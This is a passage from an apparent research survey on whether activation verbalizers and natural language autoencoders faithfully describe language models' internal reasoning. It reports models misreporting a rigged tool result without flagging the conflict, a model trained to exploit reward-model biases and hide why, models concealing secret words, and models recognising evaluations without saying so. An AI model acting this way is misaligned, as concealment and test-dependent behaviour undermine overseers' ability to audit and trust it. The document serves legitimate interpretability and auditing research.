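| At least hints at reasoning that could lead to the output | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Looks like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |
| At least hints at a mistake that could explain the output | – | 6% | – | 3% |

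The graders agreed almost perfectly about outputs but much less about intermediate values and mistakes, so the lower rows are less certain than the upper ones.

We would expect this large gap between right and wrong answers if the verbalizer were inventing the steps. Once it has recovered the problem, it can make up steps to the right answer much more easily than steps to one particular wrong answer. The gap exists not only because right answers are easier to predict. Across the full set of problems, among the Gemma explanations that predicted the output, 90% hinted at reasoning when the output was right and 46% when it was wrong.

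But a verbalizer that does report hidden reasoning could produce the same gap, because a model that gets a problem wrong may have had no coherent method for the verbalizer to report. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in one case, where Gemma was asked for the remainder when the 100th Fibonacci number is divided by 4. Gemma answered 2, but the right answer is 3. The explanation correctly stated that the remainders repeat every six terms. Gemma may have retrieved that fact and then made a mistake, or the verbalizer may have recognised the problem and supplied the fact itself.

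### The slope problem

One of the best explanations was for a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The calculation is

$$\frac{9 - (-5)}{6 - (-1)} = \frac{14}{7} = 2$$

Gemma answered 2. The explanation gave the formula for a slope and listed several values that might come next, including "2", "1.5" and "14/7".

The fraction 14/7 appears in neither the problem nor the output. A verbalizer working backward from the answer would be unlikely to produce it, since infinitely many fractions equal 2. It also appeared with different worked examples in the prompt and at nearby layers, so it probably wasn't a fluke.

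That leaves two possible sources for the 14/7 in the explanation. Gemma may have computed it and the verbalizer read it, or the verbalizer may have recovered the coordinates and done the subtractions itself. The explanation never gives the coordinates, and explanations in this test usually garbled the numbers in the problems. This weakly favours the first possibility, because a verbalizer may recover more than it writes down. A problem where Gemma gets one subtraction wrong and the explanation contains the same wrong difference would be better evidence, but explanations before wrong answers rarely contained any usable working.

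Other explanations reached the right output through a different calculation. One problem was how many 24-cent cans of soup a person can buy for a dollar, and Gemma correctly answered 4. The explanation described dividing a dollar by 25 cents. Gemma may have rounded 24 to 25, as a person might, or the verbalizer may have invented a calculation about small change that comes to 4. Llama also gave the right answer, but its explanation described dividing 166 by 4 to get 41.

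Even when an explanation gives a correct method, the model may not have used it. For the number of diagonals in an octagon, the explanation gave the standard formula, $n(n-3)/2$, and the right answer, 20. The formula appeared consistently from layer 38 and the answer from layer 39. This order is consistent with the model applying the formula, but also with it recalling a memorized answer and the formula alongside it.

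### Invented explanations as a baseline

An explanation that contains real details of the model's reasoning should help the reconstructor rebuild the activation better than one without them. The researchers compared the NLAs' reconstructions with a constant vector, the average direction of the activations on these problems. For Qwen, the constant was closer to the real activations. When the researchers varied the price of the soup, which changes the answer and little else, the constant was closer than the reconstructions from all three NLAs.

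An NLA's FVE on the variants is below zero if its error is larger than the error from always guessing their average. The same NLA can still have an FVE of 0.7 or more on ordinary text, where most of its score comes from telling very different passages apart. Variants of one soup problem differ by much less than the NLA's usual error.

Explanations can score below zero and still reflect the numbers. Gemma's reconstructions depended on the price, while Qwen's showed almost no sign of it. Part of Qwen's poor score on the full set of problems came from an error that was the same every time. When the researchers corrected for it on the easiest problems, more than three quarters of the reconstructions beat the constant. But the score is too coarse to support a detail as small as 14/7.

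The second baseline was a set of fake explanations that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from only the problems and some sample explanations, without access to any activation. The researchers scored these with the same reconstructor. A single fake usually did worse than the real explanation, but the best of ten did equally well.

Choosing the best of ten gives the fakes an advantage, because the reconstructor is used to pick the guess that fits. The real explanations therefore seem to contain something that a single guess from the text lacks. This needn't be the reasoning steps, since a better idea of the model's likely output might be enough. To support a claim about reasoning, the real explanation should beat the best of a very large number of fakes.

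The researchers also tested an activation oracle for Qwen3 8B. Given activations from the text of the problem, the oracle reliably wrote good solutions with the right answer, about as often when the target model had got the problem badly wrong as when it had not. A faithful report of a failed attempt would not be a correct solution, so the oracle was almost certainly solving the problems itself.

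They then withheld those activations. The target model wrote a row of x's before answering, and the oracle read only the activations from that row. Some replies were correct, such as $8!/(2^4 \times 4!) = 105$ for the number of ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Others were just as fluent but solved a different problem. For a problem about a bucket that holds 10 gallons and loses 2 gallons every ten minutes, the oracle described filling 4 litres at 2 litres per ten minutes.

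These models may also do little hidden reasoning for a verbalizer to find. At the layer that Gemma's NLA reads, linear probes predicted the first output token no better than always guessing "1". This is weak evidence, because the probes had little training data. If the answer hasn't formed by that layer, even a perfect verbalizer would have little to report. In that case, when an explanation names the answer, the verbalizer must have got it from somewhere other than the model's own result.

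### Editing an explanation to change the output

An explanation can also serve as a recipe for an intervention. If $z$ is the original text and $z_{\text{edit}}$ is the same text with one idea changed, the reconstructor turns both into activations, and the researcher adds their difference to the target model's activation $h$:

$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edit}}) - AR(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

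Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. If the explanation correctly describes what the model represents, the output should change as the edit implies.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether editing an explanation could change how a model completes a couplet. The first line ends in "grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second with "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that explanation, then used the edited version to steer the model at the line break only. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with one reconstructed from the edited explanation had no effect on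 Opus 4.6, although it worked on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

This shows that the edited direction affects the rhyme. However, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, adding a vector made from text that repeatedly mentions mice might promote the word "mouse" even if the model had planned nothing. Their second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at the end of that line and steered the model with the resulting vector. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector.

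This is the better experiment because the edit doesn't mention the new output. However, Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number when the line of code is absent, so any vector that disrupts how the model processes that line could bring back the odd numbers without making the model treat even numbers as penalised. Small changes to the prompt also alter the behaviour, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

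The maths test shows why a random vector may be too easy a comparison. One problem asked for the smallest $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The explanation mentioned pseudoprimes and Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes. The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which seems to explain Gemma's strange answer. When the researchers edited the explanation to mention powers of two with composite neighbours and steered Gemma with the difference between the original and edited versions, it answered 6.

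Three checks weaken this result:

- Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the mistake from the problem and the wrong answer, without the explanation.
- Gemma itself wrote "Carmichael" in three of ten fake explanations that it produced from the same information.
- Vectors made from edits for other problems also corrected this answer 17% of the time.

Across 65 promising problems, a problem's own vector corrected the answer in 11 cases, and another problem's vector corrected it in 10. The content of the edit made almost no difference overall, so disturbing the activation was often enough to make Gemma answer correctly. On Llama, steering sometimes changed the output but never corrected it in the ten best candidates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' reward experiment needs the same comparison, using vectors made by editing something unrelated in explanations of the same kind.

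### A tool result that the model ignored

The best-supported account of hidden steps is one that matched the results of a different method. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Anthropic's auditors noticed that it sometimes ignored what its tools returned. In one test, the user asked for a sum whose answer is 491 and told the model to run code, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

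NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later relied on that value instead of the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, before the tool had run. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both its early result and the tool's, but more strongly on the early one.

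The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the wrongly reported number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. The graph doesn't test that conclusion.

The explanation is easy to guess, so most of its credibility comes from the graph. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for the five most likely explanations. Both models ranked the correct one first in all ten attempts.

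They did the same for three more of the NLA paper's cases: the rhyme, the replies in Russian, and a model that kept stating a wrong answer after working out the right one. In every case, the cause found with the NLA was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The verbalizer may still have read the cause from the activation, but its explanation is weak evidence of that if a model can guess the same cause from the behaviour alone.

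### Knowledge that the target model can't state

Verbalizers do better on some other kinds of hidden information. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that Qwen3 8B encodes when it processes a text but can't report when asked. They used a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English, and removed texts that revealed the answer.

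Qwen then answered the same questions, each in 32 wordings, from either the original text or NLA explanations of activations at four to eight random points in that text. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when answering from the explanations.

This is a better result than a tie with a text reader, because the model with the full text did worse. But the information isn't strictly privileged, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. The verbalizer may have read Qwen's own estimate of the writer's age, or it may have recovered the style of the text and made a better estimate than Qwen does when asked. Both would help an auditor, but they don't involve a sequence of reasoning steps.

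Bazzani and Mossing's second test comes closer to asking why a model answered as it did. Qwen received 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marked the correct option, and in the last it marked a wrong one. They kept two kinds of case where Qwen chose the marked wrong option:

| | With the misleading mark | Without it | What the explanation should reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
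| Influenced | Marked wrong option | Correct option | The mark caused the error |
| Not influenced | Marked wrong option | The same wrong option | Qwen would have made the error anyway |

In both rows, the text contains a misleading mark and the output follows it, so an explanation that reports only the mark and the answer can't separate them. Bazzani and Mossing also matched the 438 cases of each kind for difficulty, so that a judge couldn't tell them apart by assuming that Qwen gets hard questions wrong. In an earlier version of the test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked only whether the marks pointed to correct answers, which is a fact about the text.

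Scores on the harder version rose during the first 100 steps of NLA training and then stopped improving. Giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers didn't raise these scores, nor did adding a summary of the activations at earlier positions, although both changes improved some other scores. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

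### Predicting what would change an answer

They base that suggestion partly on the study by Karvonen and colleagues, who asked the same kind of question about ordinary behaviour. An automated investigator searched real conversations for surprising replies, then edited the prompts to find out which details affected the replies. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B claimed that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma made this error in 26 of 30 replies when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

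Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular edit would substantially change how often Gemma shows a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. A second model read the transcript and estimated the chance that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times per claim. The table gives AUROCs.

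| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With an NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three models, and two of the tools made Gemini much worse. The result was the same when Qwen3 8B was the target and when the predictor could use the tools more often or at more positions.

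The NLA's explanations usually described both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. A judge found such a statement for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker hints of a link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but these hints added almost nothing to what the predictor had already inferred from the transcript.

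The most instructive failure involved a tool for looking up channels on Twitch, a video streaming site. The user never named a channel, but Gemma looked up "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of another tool in the prompt, and changing that default removed the behaviour. Explanations at that word often described giving examples of famous streamers, which was plausible because xqc is one, but was the wrong cause. The predictor relied on these explanations and wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. With only the transcript, it had identified that the name appeared nowhere except in that default, and got the claim right.

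In another case, the NLA helped. Gemma had wrongly described a piece of code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising a program. The explanations repeated that idea and contained nothing about the surrounding code, which suggested a memorised association. The predictor then correctly switched to predicting that Gemma would make the same mistake when shown the snippet alone. Failures in other cases cancelled out such successes.

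The test covers only behaviour whose causes can be isolated by editing the prompt, and nobody knows how well a perfect reader of activations could score. The tools could not run interventions, because an intervention would almost amount to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to predict. Still, the result is consistent with the difference between what an activation encodes and how the model uses it. One activation can encode both "max" and the wrong range, but whether changing "max" would change the range depends on how the model processes other inputs.

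Models trained to predict how edits change their responses didn't have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour either. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same experiments, and each model predicted the other's responses to edits as well as the other model did. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-explanation with the same two models, but on the narrower task of predicting what happens when a hint is removed. Karvonen and colleagues can't fully explain the difference, but suggest that such advantages may be fragile or may need more training data when the behaviour is this varied.

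### Better reconstruction, worse explanations

More NLA training doesn't reliably help with these questions. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs of 500 steps each. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 steps. Some kept rising after that, but the scores for a book's historical period and for methods on maths problems fell, even as reconstruction improved.

They offer three reasons why useful information may be missing from an explanation: the activation may not contain it, the reward may not encourage reporting it, or the verbalizer may not have learned to report it yet. They think the reward is the most likely reason for the two falling scores, because the verbalizer could report the information earlier in training. Later training may have replaced it with text that helps the reconstructor more.

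Another of their experiments suggests that such text might be copied from the source. They trained an NLA that reads activations from 12 consecutive positions. On average, its explanations shared a run of 11.2 tokens with the source text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the text instead of an explanation reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA. Copying the text could therefore account for most of the NLA's score.

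The fall in the maths score is harder to interpret. The judge accepted any method that was plausible given the problem and the answer, such as "using Vieta's formula". Nobody checked whether Qwen had used that method, so an invented one could pass. The decline might mean that the verbalizer reported less of Qwen's reasoning, or that it made up fewer plausible methods. The decline in the historical-period score is a real loss of information, because the period has a known right answer.

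Explanations can improve on one measure of quality while getting worse on another. Early in the training runs where Lek and colleagues saw unsupported claims increase, the explanations got better at distinguishing closely matched texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book".

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a judge to the last 50 steps of training. The judge compared each explanation with the source text and several continuations written by Qwen, rewarding accurate claims and penalising false ones. Using the judge throughout training made the explanations vague, but using it only at the end made checkable claims substantially more accurate. They instructed the judge to neither reward nor penalise claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state. The judge therefore doesn't penalise an invented account of how Qwen reached an answer,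 as long as the verbalizer's claims about the text are right.

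## Tests on models with planted or manipulated internal states

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need to know a fact about the target model's internal state from a source other than the text or the answer. Otherwise, an explainer that relies on the text or the answer can score as well as one that reads the internal state.

Researchers have obtained models with known internal facts by fine-tuning secrets into them, building networks that run a known algorithm, using random networks that have learned nothing, or pushing a hidden state in a known direction.

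### Secret words

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known property so that they can study it. Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on three kinds from earlier work. The first kind plays Taboo, the word game described earlier, and consists of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that each hint at a different secret word. The second acts as though the user has a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The third, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows instructions written in base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits) in the prompt and never reveals them.

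The oracles identified 21% of the Taboo words, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. They scored 59% on the encoded instructions, compared with 52%. On two of the three tasks, they matched or beat the best prompting-only method.

The Taboo result is good evidence that the oracle reads activations. The prompts don't contain the word, and the oracle trained only on the original Gemma, so it never learned the secret. The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. An explainer could recover the encoded instruction from the activations and decode it itself, which would be input recovery. On the gender task, it could guess correctly half the time. An oracle with narrower training scored 91% on gender with the best learning rate and 65% with the next best, so performance on that task also depends heavily on tuning.

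NLAs can also find such words without being retrained for the altered model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to twelve Taboo models, built from four base models and three words. The explanations gave the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

### A hidden objective

In a more demanding test, the explainer must give the reason behind a model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward model, the model that scores answers during training. Haiku's training text included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why.

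An AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigated this model with various tools. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented reward-model biases. Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's explanations described this as a known reward-model bias. However, NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, search worked well and the NLA didn't improve the results.

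The NLA had not trained on the invented documents, but it started from the weights of the model under audit, which already encoded what those documents taught. Its explanations could therefore have come from its own weights rather than the activations, as in Li and colleagues' reversed test with invented people. A matching control would run this NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If the explanations still mentioned reward-model biases, the activations wouldn't be the source.

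One result suggests that the NLA's explanations depend on the activations and not only on knowledge in its weights. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned specific biases but not the reward-model concept that connects them. If the NLAs for both layers started from the same weights, knowledge in those weights alone should have produced the concept at both. An auditor can therefore miss the central fact by choosing the wrong layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose their layer because earlier work had located the concept there.

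An auditor may not care whether the concept came from the activations or from the copied weights, since both belong to the suspect model. The success shows that the whole procedure can uncover a planted objective, but because the concept could have come from the weights, it is weaker evidence that any particular explanation describes the activation it came from.

### Secrets that are too easy to read

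Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject may also make the secret unrealistically easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five token positions:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right]$$

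Patchscopes turned the average into words about the fine-tuning subject, even though the texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Adding the average to the model's activations also made the model write text like its fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking began to insert recipes into unrelated answers.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 model organisms. The agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of them, compared with 39% for an agent that could only prompt the models, up to 50 times.

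They suspect overfitting, because if every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. An experiment supports this: replacing the part of the activation along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's value made the fine-tuned models worse on their fine-tuning data, but made two of the three models tested better on ordinary text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. But the extra data also made it harder to plant the false facts, particularly in a small Llama model.

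This is a serious objection to using such models as stand-ins for production models, because ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. An explainer that finds a secret present in every activation may be unable to read a state that lasts only a few tokens. Karvonen and colleagues anticipated the problem and trained their Taboo and gender models on data that was 90% general chat, so the objection has less force against those results.

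It is a stronger objection to some 2026 results with NLAs. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer the difference between the two models' activations on the same prompt. They first used word analogies such as king − man + woman to check that the verbalizer could handle sums and differences. At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of the explanations contained the expected word, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted one.

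They then tested 20 Taboo words on each of four target models. The verbalizer named the secret word most often at positions before the user's message. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the user's message can't affect activations at these positions. The verbalizer must have been reading a fixed trace, as Minder and colleagues would predict. At positions inside the user's message, the chance that at least one of four explanations named the word was mostly below 30%.

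Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted how often the explanations for each model contained the other models' secrets, a control that other secret-word tests should copy. Most words appeared mainly for the right model, but the NLAs mentioned "book" for nearly everything, so the high score for that word meant little. The researchers also rewarded the Qwen verbalizer for naming secrets during further training on six of the words. On models with seven other words, its success rate rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, and it seldom gave another model's word. The same training raised the Gemma verbalizer's rate only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

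NLAs did less well in a comparison on three models fine-tuned to give harmful advice. On a scale of 1 to 5, an agent using Minder and colleagues' method averaged 3.55, one using an activation oracle 3.18, one using an NLA 2.67, and one that could only prompt the models 1.80. The NLA's explanations usually opened with a text's style and format and mentioned its subject in passing, so the agent tended to mistake the format for the main finding.

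### Networks that run a known algorithm

A planted secret is only one fact about a very large network, whereas researchers know every step of a compiled network, though such networks are small. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer. One such program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The compiled network first marks each token as x or not x, then averages those marks. Each intermediate value has its own part of the residual stream, so anyone can look up whether and where the network computed it.

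This would make a strict test of explainers, especially with pairs of networks that give the same answers by different steps. In the earlier example, one network would reach 30 through 36 and the other through 10. Such pairs are easy to produce. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) generated about 533,000 random programs and examined 10,000 of them. About 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, while only about 5% had identical code.

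Thurnherr and Riesen trained a model to recover the program a network was compiled from, using the network's weights rather than its activations. The model reproduced the program exactly in 26% of cases, and in 73% it wrote a program with the same input-output behaviour. They count all of the 73% as valid, which is too generous for a test of faithfulness because a program can give the right outputs by steps the network never takes. Some of the mismatches are trivial, such as taking the absolute value of a number that is never negative, so the share of faithful programs lies between 26% and 73%.

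Lindner and colleagues suggested in 2023 that compiled networks could be used to test probes. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a verbalizer on a compiled network. One obstacle is that a verbalizer usually starts as a copy of its target model, and a compiled network can't write sentences. A separate language model would have to learn to read the network's activations, with only a narrow set to learn from.

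Compiled networks are also unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two values share the same directions. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made 86 more realistic networks by training them to follow known algorithms, nearly all of them taken from compiled networks. They decided in advance which parts of the network should hold each intermediate value. During training they swapped activations between a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, and penalised two kinds of error:

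$$\ell\big(A(b;\, V \leftarrow s),\; N(b;\, \Pi(V) \leftarrow s)\big) + w\,\ell\big(y_b,\; N(b;\, U \leftarrow s)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the algorithm, $N$ the network, $V$ an intermediate value, $\Pi(V)$ the parts assigned to it, $U$ any part with no assigned value, and $y_b$ the correct answer for $b$. In the earlier swap from 8 × 5 − 1 into 12 × 3 − 6, the first term requires the network to output 34 when the product changes from 36 to 40. The second requires the answer to stay at 30 when any unassigned part is swapped, so the network can't compute the answer in those parts instead. Training continued until the main networks met both requirements on every validation example.

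This avoids the problem with flexible alignment maps, because Gupta and colleagues fixed the map first and trained the network to fit it.

They used these networks to compare methods that search for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. They left out sparse autoencoders because each network does only one task and holds too few concepts for a fair test. They also consider the networks unsuitable for testing descriptions in ordinary language, so verbalizers have not been tested against the most certain ground truth available.

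### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no concepts. If an explainer scores the same on it as on the trained target model, the score isn't evidence that the target model learned anything for the explainer to find.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with three random versions of each. The first replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and spread, the second did the same but kept the trained word vectors, and the third used the weights from before training. As a control, they also gave the trained models fresh random noise in place of each word vector, so that a word had no consistent representation.

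They trained a sparse autoencoder on each version and had a language model describe each feature. They then scored the descriptions by how well they predicted the feature's activity, much as Huang and colleagues did for their concepts. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were often similar too. On the smallest models, the trained version had a clearer lead.

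Descriptions of features in random networks can be true. A random network still carries information about which token it received, so a feature may respond only to the word "compass", and a description saying so will predict its activity perfectly. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, while in the random models features responded to only one or a few tokens even in later layers.

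Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't by itself show that a method has recovered learned computation, and they recommend random networks as a routine baseline. The result doesn't show that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Language may be an unusually easy case, since single words already carry a lot of meaning. Earlier work on chess games found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

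Random networks could also show when a verbalizer is recovering the input text from the activations. If a verbalizer trained on a random network's activations still gives "36" as the intermediate value in 12 × 3 − 6, it must have done the multiplication itself. A lower score than on the trained network would be harder to interpret, because a random network may also preserve less of the text.

### Pushing a belief up and down

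Nobody can plant the internal states that auditors care about most, or look up whether a model has them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested when it didn't mention a test. They couldn't observe this belief, but they could try to strengthen or weaken it and check whether the NLA's explanations changed accordingly.

For each transcript, they took explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's replies, and a grader marked the transcript as "aware" if any one of them referred to a test. They then made three comparisons:

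| Manipulation | Expected effect on the belief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use real conversations instead of tests | Weaker | The NLA flagged 4% of real coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests |
| Add or subtract a vector for "this is a test" | Stronger or weaker | The rate moved as expected on all six tests |
| Rewrite test prompts to look more realistic | Weaker | The rate was equal or lower on all eleven tests, though several differences were within the noise |

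On 7 of those 10 tests, the model never mentioned being tested in any transcript, so the NLA provided information that a search of the transcripts would have missed.

Two of the comparisons do not rule out input recovery, because they change how much the text looks like a test. The 4% came from two coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations. The NLA may have picked up the topic of testing in those sessions rather than a belief about the session.

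The comparison with the added vector is better evidence, because the researchers changed the activations directly. But they built that vector from a prompt saying that the model was being tested. As with the "pirate" vector, an explainer could report the added concept even if it could not read the same belief when it arises naturally. The vector may also have changed the replies, which the NLA was reading.

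Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the rates are useful only for comparisons, and that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes 20% of the time that it is being tested. Any one of 50 explanations is enough to flag a transcript, so even rare false alarms can produce a high rate. If each explanation had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, about 22% of transcripts would be flagged even if the model never suspected a test. The rates can also be too low. On a test where the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model openly wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the NLA flagged.

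### A model that marks its own suspicion

Another approach is to train the model to reveal the state in a code that isn't given to the explainers. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put § in its reply whenever it believed it was being tested. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models with this habit, then trained it not to discuss tests or the sign in its reasoning. The presence or absence of § gives a separate label for every prompt, unlike a secret word that stays the same in every conversation.

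The sign does seem to track something about testing. It appeared in almost every reply to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and in 15% of replies to real user messages. When the prompt stated that the model was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every set tested. On harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test, the rate rose from 5% to 94% when the prompt stated that the model was being evaluated.

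But the label covers only part of what people mean by test awareness. The sign tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen would write that it was seeing a test question. It was slightly less likely to appear on prompts where the original suspected that someone was testing its behaviour, which matters more for safety. When the model acted as an agent with tools, the sign rarely appeared, even when the prompt stated that the model was being evaluated.

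Donnelly and colleagues tried ten linear probes, an activation oracle and the Jacobian lens (a method from Gurnee and colleagues that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce). They fitted all of these on the original Qwen, so none of them could have learned what § meant. The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each when predicting the sign from the position just before the model began to reason.

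| Test set | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user messages) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Even these modest medians overstate how well the methods work. Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of ten probes, 22 versions of the lens and 18 of the oracle by their scores on these same sets. On BBH, the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, better than any of the three methods. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle. A copy of the model without the oracle's training reached 0.580 over all four sets when the best of the same 18 versions was picked, so the oracle's training added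 little.

The methods may have scored low because there was no readable belief to find. The model might form its suspicion later, while it reasons, although the scores were mostly no better at later positions. Nobody trained a probe on the sign itself, which would have shown how much the activations contain. The study also didn't test NLAs. If an NLA scored well on this model and beat a text reader, that would be more convincing evidence than the three manipulations above.

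### Realism against certainty

The four approaches have different weaknesses, and the table compares them on the points that matter most for a test of faithfulness.

| Source of the known fact | Realism | Certainty about the internal fact | What could pass without reading the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned secret or objective | Fairly high, but narrow training can leave an unnatural trace | High that the model learned it, lower that it is active at a given token | Reading a constant trace, or a verbalizer with the secret in its own weights |
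| Compiled network, or one trained to follow an algorithm | Low | Almost complete for every step | Input recovery, unless two networks give the same answers by different steps |
| Random network | None | Certain that it learned nothing | Nothing, since a high score here reveals a shortcut |
| Manipulated belief | Highest, as it works on production models | Low, as researchers know only the direction of the change | A text reader, whenever the manipulation changes the text |

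Donnelly and colleagues' model falls between the first and last rows. Every prompt has a label and the state is present only some of the time, but the labels are only as reliable as the training that taught the model to use the sign.

Fine-tuned secrets are the most useful of these for checking whether an explainer reads activations at all. They are less useful for checking whether it describes a process, because a secret word is a fact the model holds, not a step in a calculation. The compiled networks do test whether an explainer describes a process, but they are so small that success might not carry over to a real language model. Researchers could come closer to testing this in a real model by training two copies of it to reach the same answers by different steps, confirming the steps with swaps, and comparing the explainer's accounts of the two copies on identical text.
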